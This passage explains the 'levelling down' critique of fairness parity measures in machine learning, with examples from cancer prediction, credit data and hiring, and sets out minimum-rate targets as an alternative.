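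| Move both halfway | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Raise K | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Lowering J's scores to match the other group's reduces the distance to zero but helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and their criticism applies to parity measures in general. Parity holds whenever the same share of each group gets the favourable decision, whether that share is 0%, 100% or anything in between. Developers usually choose the most accurate option. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the most accurate repair tends to raise one group and lower the other.

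They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. That step misses more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

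Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360 on the Adult and German Credit data. In each of the corrections they report, the gap closed partly because results got worse for the group that had been ahead. Standard reports don't show this because they give only the gap. An auditor can detect it by comparing each group's scores before and after the correction, using the signed parts of W1 to see whether the group gained or lost.

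The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, each job that group J loses goes to someone in group K. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize losses that do not help anyone else.

They would keep parity measures as a warning sign but use minimum rates to choose a model. For example, a hospital could require the system to find at least 80% of future cancers in every group, without changing the results for any group that does better. This usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does, because the developer has to change decisions the model is more confident about.

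Levelling up can also harm people when the favourable decision does not always benefit them. To test 81% of white Americans for diabetes, doctors would have to include people with a risk below 1%. Raising K's scores to match J's would give loans to people who, if the original scores were right, have a 50% to 60% chance of defaulting. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to slower remedies, such as better medical data and wider access to care, which could improve results for the worse-off group without making another group worse off.
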